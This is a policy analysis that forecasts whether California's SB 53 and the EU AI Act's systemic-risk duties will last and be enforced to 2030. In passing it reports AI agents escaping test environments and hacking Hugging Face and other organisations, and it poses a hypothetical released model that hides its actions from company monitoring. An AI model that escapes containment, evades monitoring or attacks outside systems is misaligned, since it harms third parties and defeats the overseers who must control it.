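- require tests by state-licensed auditors, whom state officials might assign;
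- make developers show that they can shut a model down, and let the state order a shutdown if they refuse;
- make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and let the state limit the practice;
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the state Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. The idea of having the state assign auditors responds to this problem. State-assigned auditors could also give the attorney general evidence that he now has to get from the developer.

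In late November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. That timetable looks too short, because the new legislature doesn't meet until 7 December and, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), any special session is more likely to be called by his successor. Without a special session, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, the first day of the two-year window for judging whether SB 53 is enforced.

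Lawmakers could add the new duties to SB 53 or repeal it and pass a new law. They did the latter in 2026 with the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, part of which a court had blocked. AB 226 repealed that act and replaced it with a similar but stricter law, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. If they did the same to SB 53, a forecast question based only on whether "SB 53" was in force would resolve "no", even though California had strengthened its rules.

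### The governor and attorney general until 2031

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, beat the Republican Steve Hilton in the race for governor (KPBS, *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins California governor’s race, defeating Republican Steve Hilton*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta, also a Democrat, won re-election with about 64% of the vote (NBC Palm Springs, *Rob Bonta Wins Attorney General Race; Raul Ruiz Reelected to Congress*, 2026). Their terms run from January 2027 to January 2031, so both could be in office throughout 2028 and 2029.

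Bonta might leave early. He became attorney general in 2021 because Becerra left the job for President Biden's cabinet, and a Democratic president elected in 2028 could offer Bonta a post too. Becerra would then choose Bonta's replacement.

Becerra became more definite about AI during the autumn. In September he wouldn't commit to the guidelines in Newsom's order, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In November he called the experts' report "a starting point" and said he would move quickly to legislate on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The November statement is better evidence of what he'll do, because it is more specific and he made it as governor-elect. He could still settle for much less once companies lobby against particular clauses.

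Those companies matter a great deal to the state's budget. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this investment helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. If the investment stopped, a governor might hesitate to add to the industry's costs. This threatens the new proposals more than it threatens SB 53, which costs a large developer so little that weakening it would save almost nothing.

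These figures are assumptions about what California's lawmakers will do by 1 January 2030, and they exclude action by Congress or the courts. There is a 1% chance that lawmakers repeal SB 53 without an equivalent replacement, and a 14% chance that they replace it with a law that has the same main duties. There is an 85% chance that SB 53 stays, probably with amendments.

### The enforcement record so far

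The 2026 incidents led the attorney general to open a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in August and to sue OpenAI in November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the lawsuit as the first by any state over the agents' cyberattacks.

The table shows how these acts and two outside accusations relate to SB 53.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Connection to SB 53 |
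|---|---|---|
| August | Attorney General investigates the Hugging Face attack | He also said he was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general |
| September | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments | Direct, but only an allegation by a private group |
| End of September | Attorney General subpoenas OpenAI | Part of the wider investigation into its models |
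| 12 November | Nonprofits sue five AI companies | They allege violations, but only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties |
| 16 November | Attorney General sues OpenAI | Claims under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law |

There may be others, since incident reports are confidential and the attorney general doesn't have to announce every inquiry. The first official figures on incident reports are due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services has to start publishing anonymised totals each year.

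IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in the November suit. The state alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about how safe its testing was and letting its agents into other organisations' systems, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the rate for unfair competition, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The state could still use SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful".

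The lower rate can still produce a much bigger penalty, because a court can count every misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, for how it marketed pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court instead counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total.

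The older laws also let a judge order a company to change how it tests models, while under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only a civil penalty. An attorney general who wants to change a laboratory's behaviour therefore has good reasons to leave SB 53 out of a lawsuit, or to use it only to support another claim. This is probably the biggest obstacle to SB 53 passing the enforcement test.

The 80 incidents also suggest that SB 53's reporting system may catch little. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the number is higher than any OpenAI had publicly disclosed. Many of these incidents probably fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI may not have had to report them.

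### From a missed report to a penalty

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a large developer discovers that one of its released models has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring system. The behavior did not occur in a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has until 16 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, but decides not to. In June an employee tells the attorney general.

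| Step | Who has to act | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a reportable incident | The developer | It argues that the risk didn't materially increase, or that it hadn't yet "discovered" the incident |
| Tell the state | The developer, or failing that an employee or outsider | Nobody outside the company knows |
| Review the report | Office of Emergency Services | It can't fine anyone, and it may pass a report on but doesn't have to |
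| Investigate | Attorney General | The company hands over very little, and he has to ask a court to enforce his subpoena |
| Sue or settle | Attorney General | He has more urgent cases, or prefers another law |
| Impose a penalty | A judge | The company raises a free speech defence, then appeals |

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover", so a company could argue that the reporting period began only when its internal review ended. In this example, the case continued because of an employee. If only two managers had known about the incident and they had wanted to keep it quiet, the case would have ended at the second step.

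California says its case against OpenAI ran into trouble during the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta had already announced plans in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

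A missed deadline is one of the easier violations to prove, because the state needs to show only what the company knew and when. Proving that a developer broke its own safety framework is harder and depends on the framework's wording. A developer that commits to testing every model before staff use it is in breach if it skips one, but a developer that says it "generally aims" to test models may not be. xAI's framework is thin, so an attorney general would find very little in it to enforce.

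SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation but gives private parties no right to sue over other violations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). If the attorney general declines a case over one of those other violations, nobody else can bring it.

A case can count as enforcement before it reaches the last step. In the example, a public subpoena in autumn 2028 that cited the missed report would be enough, even if the judge didn't impose a penalty until 2031.

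### How long the privacy law took

The California Consumer Privacy Act is the nearest precedent for how soon the state enforces a new technology law. It took effect on 1 January 2020, and the attorney general could enforce it from 1 July 2020. The first public settlement came more than two years later, on 24 August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million.

That was almost 32 months after the law took effect and almost 26 months after enforcement could begin. SB 53 had no such grace period, so I count both intervals from 1 January 2026. The longer one would put the first SB 53 settlement in late August 2028 and the shorter one in late February 2028, both within the 2028–29 window.

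This is only one case, and the two laws differ. The privacy law originally gave companies 30 days after a notice to fix a violation, and many did, which kept their cases out of the public record. SB 53 has no such period, so a case could become public sooner. But the privacy law covers thousands of businesses, while SB 53's penalties apply to only a handful. At the privacy law's early rate of settlements per company, SB 53 would almost certainly have none by 2030. That rate is probably too low for SB 53, because the attorney general watches OpenAI far more closely than he watches an average retailer.

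The next settlement under the privacy law, with the delivery company DoorDash, came 18 months after Sephora's. Even a law the state enforces can go a long time between public cases, so one SB 53 settlement in 2027 wouldn't guarantee another formal act of enforcement in the following two years.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put similar duties on frontier developers. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

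These laws would limit the damage if SB 53 stopped being enforced for a reason specific to California, such as a repeal or an agreement with the federal government. Californians could still read any framework that a company had to publish for New York. But California's attorney general couldn't sue over a breach, and the state would no longer receive the incident reports.

They would also help after some court rulings. A Ninth Circuit decision against SB 53's disclosure duties wouldn't bind the federal appeals courts that cover New York and Illinois, although judges there might find it persuasive. But a Supreme Court ruling on the same question could undermine all three laws, and the FRONTIER Act's ceiling would displace the core of each. The three laws' chances of survival are therefore not independent.

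The other laws don't count as a carry-over of SB 53, because they don't replace it. The probability should be higher for the broader question of whether any American law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. If SB 53 ended for purely Californian reasons, for example, the New York law would probably survive in most cases.

The other states also give companies a reason to ask Congress for a single national rule. That reason is weak while the three laws are nearly identical, but California's new proposals would strengthen it. A developer might then face a 48-hour deadline and state-assigned auditors in California, a 72-hour deadline in New York and another rule in Illinois. The shutdown power would worry companies even more, because one state could order them to turn off a model that people use everywhere.

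The proposals could therefore make SB 53 stronger but less likely to last. If California enacts the shutdown power or limits on automated AI research, it would be reasonable to raise the assumed chance of federal preemption in 2027–28 from 12% to about 15%. The increase should be small because Democrats in Congress are already moving towards a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

### A law obeyed on paper and never tested

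SB 53 could still be law in 2030 without ever having been enforced. In that scenario, every large developer publishes a framework and reviews it once a year. Developers send their quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which files them. They interpret the definition of an incident narrowly, so they report few. When an AI agent does something alarming, the attorney general sues for deception and nuisance, as he did in 2026, and the company settles without any finding about SB 53.

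An earlier California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be and has no penalties of its own. When the Institute for Law & AI examined it, the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun to enforce it. SB 53 is easier to enforce because it has a penalty and more specific duties, but it leaves developers similar room to be vague in the frameworks it requires.

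If SB 53 or a Californian replacement is in force and nothing blocks it, the law has an estimated 52% chance of being enforced in 2028 or 2029 and a 48% chance of going unenforced. The 52% is the product of two assumed probabilities. There is an 80% chance that the attorney general takes public, formal action over frontier AI safety against a large developer in those years. If that happens, there is a 65% chance that at least one such action relies on SB 53 or its replacement.

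The second assumption deserves the most attention. If the OpenAI case uses SB 53 to prove an unlawful practice, 85% would be a more reasonable figure for this assumption, and the chance of enforcement would rise to 68%. If Bonta brings two or three more AI safety cases by the end of 2027 and none of them mentions SB 53, 40% would be closer, and the chance of enforcement would fall to 32%. New duties with clear deadlines and outside auditors would raise the chance again, because the attorney general could prove violations of them without first arguing about what a company's framework had promised.

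## Whether the EU will repeal or weaken its systemic-risk duties

EU lawmakers reopened the AI Act in 2026, during a campaign to cut regulation, but left the systemic-risk duties unchanged. Repeal before 2030 therefore looks unlikely. The EU is more likely to narrow the duties, and its main chance to do so through legislation runs from about late 2027 to April 2029.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

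An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) began as a Commission proposal in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where national governments vote, followed on 29 June.

It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

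The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support it and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The Act became stricter in other places. Two new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

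The chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the systemic-risk duties, changed in only one place. The Commission lost the power to approve a code of practice through a binding legal act, but it must still assess whether the Code covers the duties and publish the result. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate, so the change makes little practical difference.

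The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers apply to AI systems, not to the underlying models, which the Commission already supervised alone. The Omnibus also requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

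### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules and not these duties

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Neither problem affected the systemic-risk duties, because the Code of Practice had been ready since July 2025 and the Commission itself was the enforcer.

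Politics probably helped too. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies, many of them small, while the systemic-risk duties affect a few very large developers, most of them American. These duties had also already applied for almost a year when the Omnibus passed.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Lawmakers agreed to a pause only for high-risk systems. They made that choice before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so they didn't need a major incident to persuade them to keep the systemic-risk duties.

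Most of these reasons should last until 2030. The Code already exists, and the Commission doesn't depend on 27 countries to set up their own authorities. The small number of companies covered is the reason least likely to last. As computing gets cheaper, more European developers will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, and their governments will have more reason to complain.

The high-risk rules could also indirectly lead to weaker systemic-risk duties. If the standards are late again, the EU may need another amending law before December 2027 or August 2028, and opponents could use any law that reopens the Act to add other cuts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that don't depend on the standards. That is sensible advice for companies, but the fixed dates are weak evidence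 that lawmakers won't grant another extension, since the date they moved in 2026 was also fixed.

### The review dates and the 2029 election

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the law in 2028 and 2029, and the Omnibus did not change those dates. The Commission's power to adjust the compute threshold also comes up for renewal in 2029.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | The Commission must evaluate the AI Office and report on the Act's supervision system |
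| About 1 November 2028 | It must report on how it has used its delegated powers |
| April 2029 | Parliament probably holds its last votes before the election |
| About 1 May 2029 | Last day for Parliament or the Council to oppose renewing those powers |
| June 2029 | European Parliament election |
| 1 August 2029 | The powers renew for five years unless either institution opposed it |
| 2 August 2029 | The Commission must report on the whole Act and may propose amendments |
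| 31 October 2029 | The current Commission's term ends |
| 1 January 2030 | Forecast date |

The most important review, due in August 2029, comes too late to matter much for this forecast. A new Parliament will barely have started work by then, and the Commission that writes the report will be about to leave office. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved quickly for the EU and still took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, a proposal attached to the report would not enter into force by 1 January 2030.

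The 2028 evaluations are better timed for changing the duties, because the Commission could, if it wanted to, propose a law that September and try to get it adopted by April 2029. But Article 112 requires the Commission to assess whether the AI Office needs more powers and resources, which is more likely to lead to a stronger Office than a weaker one.

A postponement can pass much faster than a full amendment. In 2025 the EU delayed its sustainability reporting and supply-chain rules within two months of the Commission's proposal. An emergency delay in autumn 2029 is therefore possible, though a new Parliament and an outgoing Commission would have to make it a priority.

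### Five ways the duties could shrink

| Route | Who must agree | Earliest realistic date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another simplification law | Commission, Parliament and Council | End of 2027 | The Commission has promised more digital simplification |
| Higher compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Mid-2027 | Lawmakers left it at 10^25 in July |
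| Softer Code or guidelines | Mainly the Commission | 2027 | The Commission is publishing more detailed advice on the Code |
| Trade concession to the US | Commission for lighter enforcement; all three institutions for a change in the law | 2027 for enforcement; 2028 for the law | The EU is pushing for global AI rules |
| Annulment by the EU courts | Judges, in a case that a company or national court brings | 2029 | The power to fine model providers is only months old |

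**Another simplification law** is the only one of the five that could plausibly remove the duties altogether. Only the Commission can propose it. It would then need a simple majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

The European Commission promises in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) to "address regulatory simplification opportunities in the transport, housing and digital areas". Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplification, said the effort includes better alignment between data protection, cybersecurity and AI obligations, according to Ekonomist's *AB'nin 2027 öncelikleri rekabetçilik ve enerji fiyatları olacak*. This could mean only a single form for reporting an incident under several laws, or it could lead to a new proposal on the AI Act. His colleague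 Maroš Šefčovič said the Commission could bring forward initiatives that aren't in the programme, so it could still propose changing the systemic-risk duties even if the programme doesn't mention them.

**A higher threshold** needs much less agreement. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. Blocking the change takes an absolute majority in Parliament (361 of 720 members) or a qualified majority in the Council, so an act could take effect even if most politicians mildly disliked it.

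However, raising the threshold can only narrow the duties, so they would still count as surviving. A tenfold increase would match California's threshold of 10^26 operations and exempt smaller developers, but the leading American companies' models would still exceed it. The Commission could still designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

If Parliament or the Council refused in 2029 to renew the Commission's power to change the threshold, the threshold would stay where it was until lawmakers changed it themselves. The duties would still apply, and they could cover more models over time, as more crossed a threshold that the Commission could no longer raise.

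A softer Code of Practice could change what companies do without changing the law. For example, if the Commission accepted a revised Code that required fewer outside evaluations, companies could have fewer done and still use the Code to show that they comply.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission's latest publication on the Code, suggests continued support for it. The report, published on 28 October, covers the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It divides that responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and gives providers a detailed checklist. Officials who planned to abandon the Code would have little reason to publish the report, though it alone doesn't prove that the Commission will keep the Code strict.

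**A trade concession** would have to work through one of the other routes, because a political promise to the US can't amend the Act. The US has sought concessions since spring 2025, when its mission to the EU lobbied against the draft Code. That August, the two sides promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. In November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules.

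The Commission's easiest concession would be to slow enforcement, which would need no vote or announcement. In November 2026 it was moving in the opposite direction. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU had renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the US midterm elections had weakened President Trump. Another tariff threat could change that, but a demand to weaken the systemic-risk duties would be one of many from the US, whose complaints have focused more on the EU's laws on online platforms.

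**Annulment** is the slowest route. The deadline for challenging the AI Act directly passed in 2024. A company can still argue that the duties are invalid when it challenges a fine or other decision against it, and a national court can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether they are.

The retailer Zalando brought a similar case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It sued in June 2023 over the Commission's decision to classify it as a very large platform, and lost in September 2025. On the same timetable, a company that sued in mid-2027 would get its first ruling in autumn 2029, with an appeal still to come. The EU courts sometimes annul whole laws, but the Data Retention Directive had been in place for eight years when they annulled it in 2014.

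### The pressure for and against deeper cuts

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that industry thought the simplification drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Many businesses see the Omnibus as a first step. When the Commission published its 2027 programme, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed the promise to look for more digital rules to simplify (*EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*).

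That evidence shows strong demand for further cuts, but not necessarily for cutting these duties. A Swedish manufacturer would gain a lot from simpler high-risk rules and almost nothing from releasing OpenAI from its duty to assess systemic risks. It may even prefer that its AI suppliers be required to test their models. Mistral is in a different position because it develops large models itself.

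On the other side, three nonprofits wrote an open letter to EU leaders in November, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they argued systemic risk had changed dramatically in 2026, because new models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems had attacked European computers. They asked the EU to enforce the rules fully, up to fining companies and removing models from the market, and to check companies' claims itself, such as how much computing power they used. The support of two of Parliament's 720 members is weak evidence of how it would vote, and Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules.

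The Commission's own programme is better evidence that the incidents changed the politics. Its first paragraph lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the year's dangers, alongside Russian attacks on EU soil and extreme drought. The Commission would find it awkward to propose dropping the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks so soon after writing this. The effect may not last until 2029, though, especially if no serious incidents occur in 2027 and 2028.

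Official reassurances are weaker evidence that the duties will survive. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November that "Simplification for the European Commission does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules.

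### What the EU did to other laws in 2025 and 2026

Many of the EU's recent retreats involved proposals that had never become law. The Commission now plans to withdraw a 2021 proposal to reform energy taxes and the proposed 2023 Green Claims Directive, which would have made companies prove their environmental claims. According to Mediafax's *Bruxelles-ul pregătește agenda legislativă pentru 2027*, governments had failed to agree on the energy taxes for five years, and the Commission gave up on the Green Claims Directive in June 2025. These cases shouldn't count as precedents for repealing duties companies already have.

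The Commission also wants to repeal 14 laws that it no longer considers fit for purpose, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Comisia Europeană*. One of them regulates the sale of butter stocks to the Soviet Union, as Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026) notes. Counting laws like this one would make repeal look far more common than it is for laws that matter.

The closer comparisons are laws that the EU had adopted and then changed.

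| Rules | Already in application? | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | No | Postponed by 12 or 16 months |
| Supply-chain due diligence | No | Postponed and limited to the largest companies |
| Products linked to deforestation | No | Postponed in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| Supply-chain checks for batteries | No | Postponed by two years |
| Sustainability reporting | Yes, for large listed companies | Exempted many companies; the largest still report |
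| 2025 emission limits for new cars | Yes | Let carmakers average their results over three years |
| AI literacy | Yes | Softened |

The EU postponed all four sets of rules that had not yet taken effect. It softened or narrowed the three that had, but repealed none of them. The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, so they belong in the second group. Companies have already paid to comply, which weakens the case for delay, and the people who benefit from a rule notice when it is removed.

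The table includes only laws that the EU weakened, so it shows what kind of change to expect but not how often change happens. For comparison, three of the EU's best-known digital laws were still in force in late 2026. The GDPR, its data protection law, had applied since 2018, although the Commission had proposed changes to it. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act had applied in full since 2024.

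The same package of proposals would repeal a 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat businesses, mostly because newer laws cover the same issues. It would also move much of the Data Governance Act into another law. If the EU ever removes the systemic-risk duties from the AI Act, it could likewise move most of their content into a new law.

When the Commission proposes simplification, it usually gets something passed. Five of its 12 omnibus packages were at least partly in force by early November 2026, and lawmakers had reached political agreement on three more, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). If the Commission included the systemic-risk duties in such a proposal, that would therefore be a more important warning than the votes that followed.

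### The chance of repeal or replacement by 2030

These probabilities are assumptions:

- There is a 50% chance that another law amending the AI Act takes effect before 2030. The high-risk deadlines and the promised digital simplification both make one plausible.
- If that happens, there is a 30% chance that it changes the systemic-risk duties.
- If it changes them, there is a 15% chance that it removes or suspends them without an equivalent, a 25% chance that it moves them into a replacement, and a 60% chance that it only trims them.
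- Separately, there is a 1% chance that a court has annulled them.

The first two figures give a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that new legislation changes the duties: about 2% for removal, 4% for replacement and 9% for trimming. With the court risk added, the duties have about a 3% chance of being gone on 1 January 2030, a 4% chance of being carried over into replacement rules and a 93% chance of being in force, possibly in a narrower form. A higher threshold or a softer Code would weaken the duties without changing these figures.

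The estimate should change sharply if the Commission publishes a proposal to amend the systemic-risk duties in time for lawmakers to pass it by April 2029. Given the record of the omnibus packages, such a proposal might have a 70% chance of becoming law. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance that the duties are gone would rise from about 3% to about 12%, and the chance that they are carried over would rise from 4% to about 18%. The 12% estimate would be far too low if the proposal called for repeal.

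## Whether the EU will enforce its systemic-risk duties

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information less than a month after it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. In November it sent more questions, about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. The working test for 2030 requires only another such request in 2028 or 2029, so the Commission is very likely to pass it if the duties survive. A fine by 2030 is much less likely.

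### From a request to a fine

The Commission could not investigate, order changes or fine anyone during the first year of the systemic-risk duties, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It now has five main enforcement powers.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | 29 August and 6 November |
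| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | None |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine a large provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None |

The Commission doesn't always have to take these steps in order. Refusing a request is itself an offence, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), so the Commission could fine a company without ever testing its model. But it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concerns. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of issuing an order.

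The AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts, can also prompt an evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel. A third of the members can ask the Office to request information, though the Office may refuse.

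According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 also sets out the detailed procedure. It covers how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission opens and closes a case, and how long the Commission has to act.

People disagree about how much power the EU has to restrict models or remove them from the market. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission says it can have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and can only impose fines. His first claim goes too far, because Article 93 does mention restriction, withdrawal and recall. But under that article the Commission tells the provider to act, and the penalty for refusing is a fine.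 Scannell is also right that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's first contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic were informal. On 31 July, officials said both companies had briefed them on their hacking incidents before going public, and left open whether the Commission would follow up formally, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

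The AI Office issued its first formal requests on 29 August, in two sets, and only the first concerns the systemic-risk duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that set asked about security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

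More than 30 companies received requests, but not all of them necessarily answered. *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), an AFP report on Boursorama dated 6 October, said only that several providers had complied, without naming them. It listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

Press accounts also disagree about when the Commission questioned the two companies about their escaped agents. On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She named no companies, but the August requests covered the same subjects, so she was almost certainly referring to those requests.

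Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents on the 6th, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Office asked how many incidents had happened, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had behaved unexpectedly. Virkkunen said the companies had already answered the first, more general request and that the Office was analysing those replies.

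This is not yet a formal investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies, and other outlets repeated the word. But when reporters in Lisbon asked Virkkunen what might happen next, she said that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. Her answer implies that the Commission had not yet opened one.

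No further step against either company had become public by early December. On 2 December the Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, but The Brussels Times reports that it used the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

The August safety requests also appear to be enough for a "yes" on the Manifold question about EU enforcement in 2026.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

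The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that models in its own tests had entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies could therefore argue that the Act didn't cover these incidents.

The Commission has given different answers to this argument:

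- In early September it told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market. It planned to assess each incident separately.
- By early October its spokesman Thomas Regnier was saying that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*
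- A Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico reports. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

A company could be covered under the September theory because it uses a model internally, even if nothing escapes, while under the October theory it is covered because of the damage outside the company.

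Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts testing entirely outside the Act. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, agree that the Act doesn't cover testing but regard this as a gap the EU should close. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who also worked on the Act, said a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption covered escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute sided with the Commission, arguing that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

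The Act's wording gives the Commission less support than Regnier's confidence suggests. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, and a company whose agent breaks into someone's server hasn't supplied anything. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well.

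The internal-use theory has a little more support in the Act's text. Under its introductory recitals, a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. The Commission could argue that an attack on outside systems did affect people's rights, for example by exposing their personal data.

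The Commission may not need to win this argument, though. The two models that attacked Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) describes only the more powerful one as unreleased, while MLex calls the models unreleased without distinguishing between them. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on the exemption, although it could argue that the version tested differed from the one sold.

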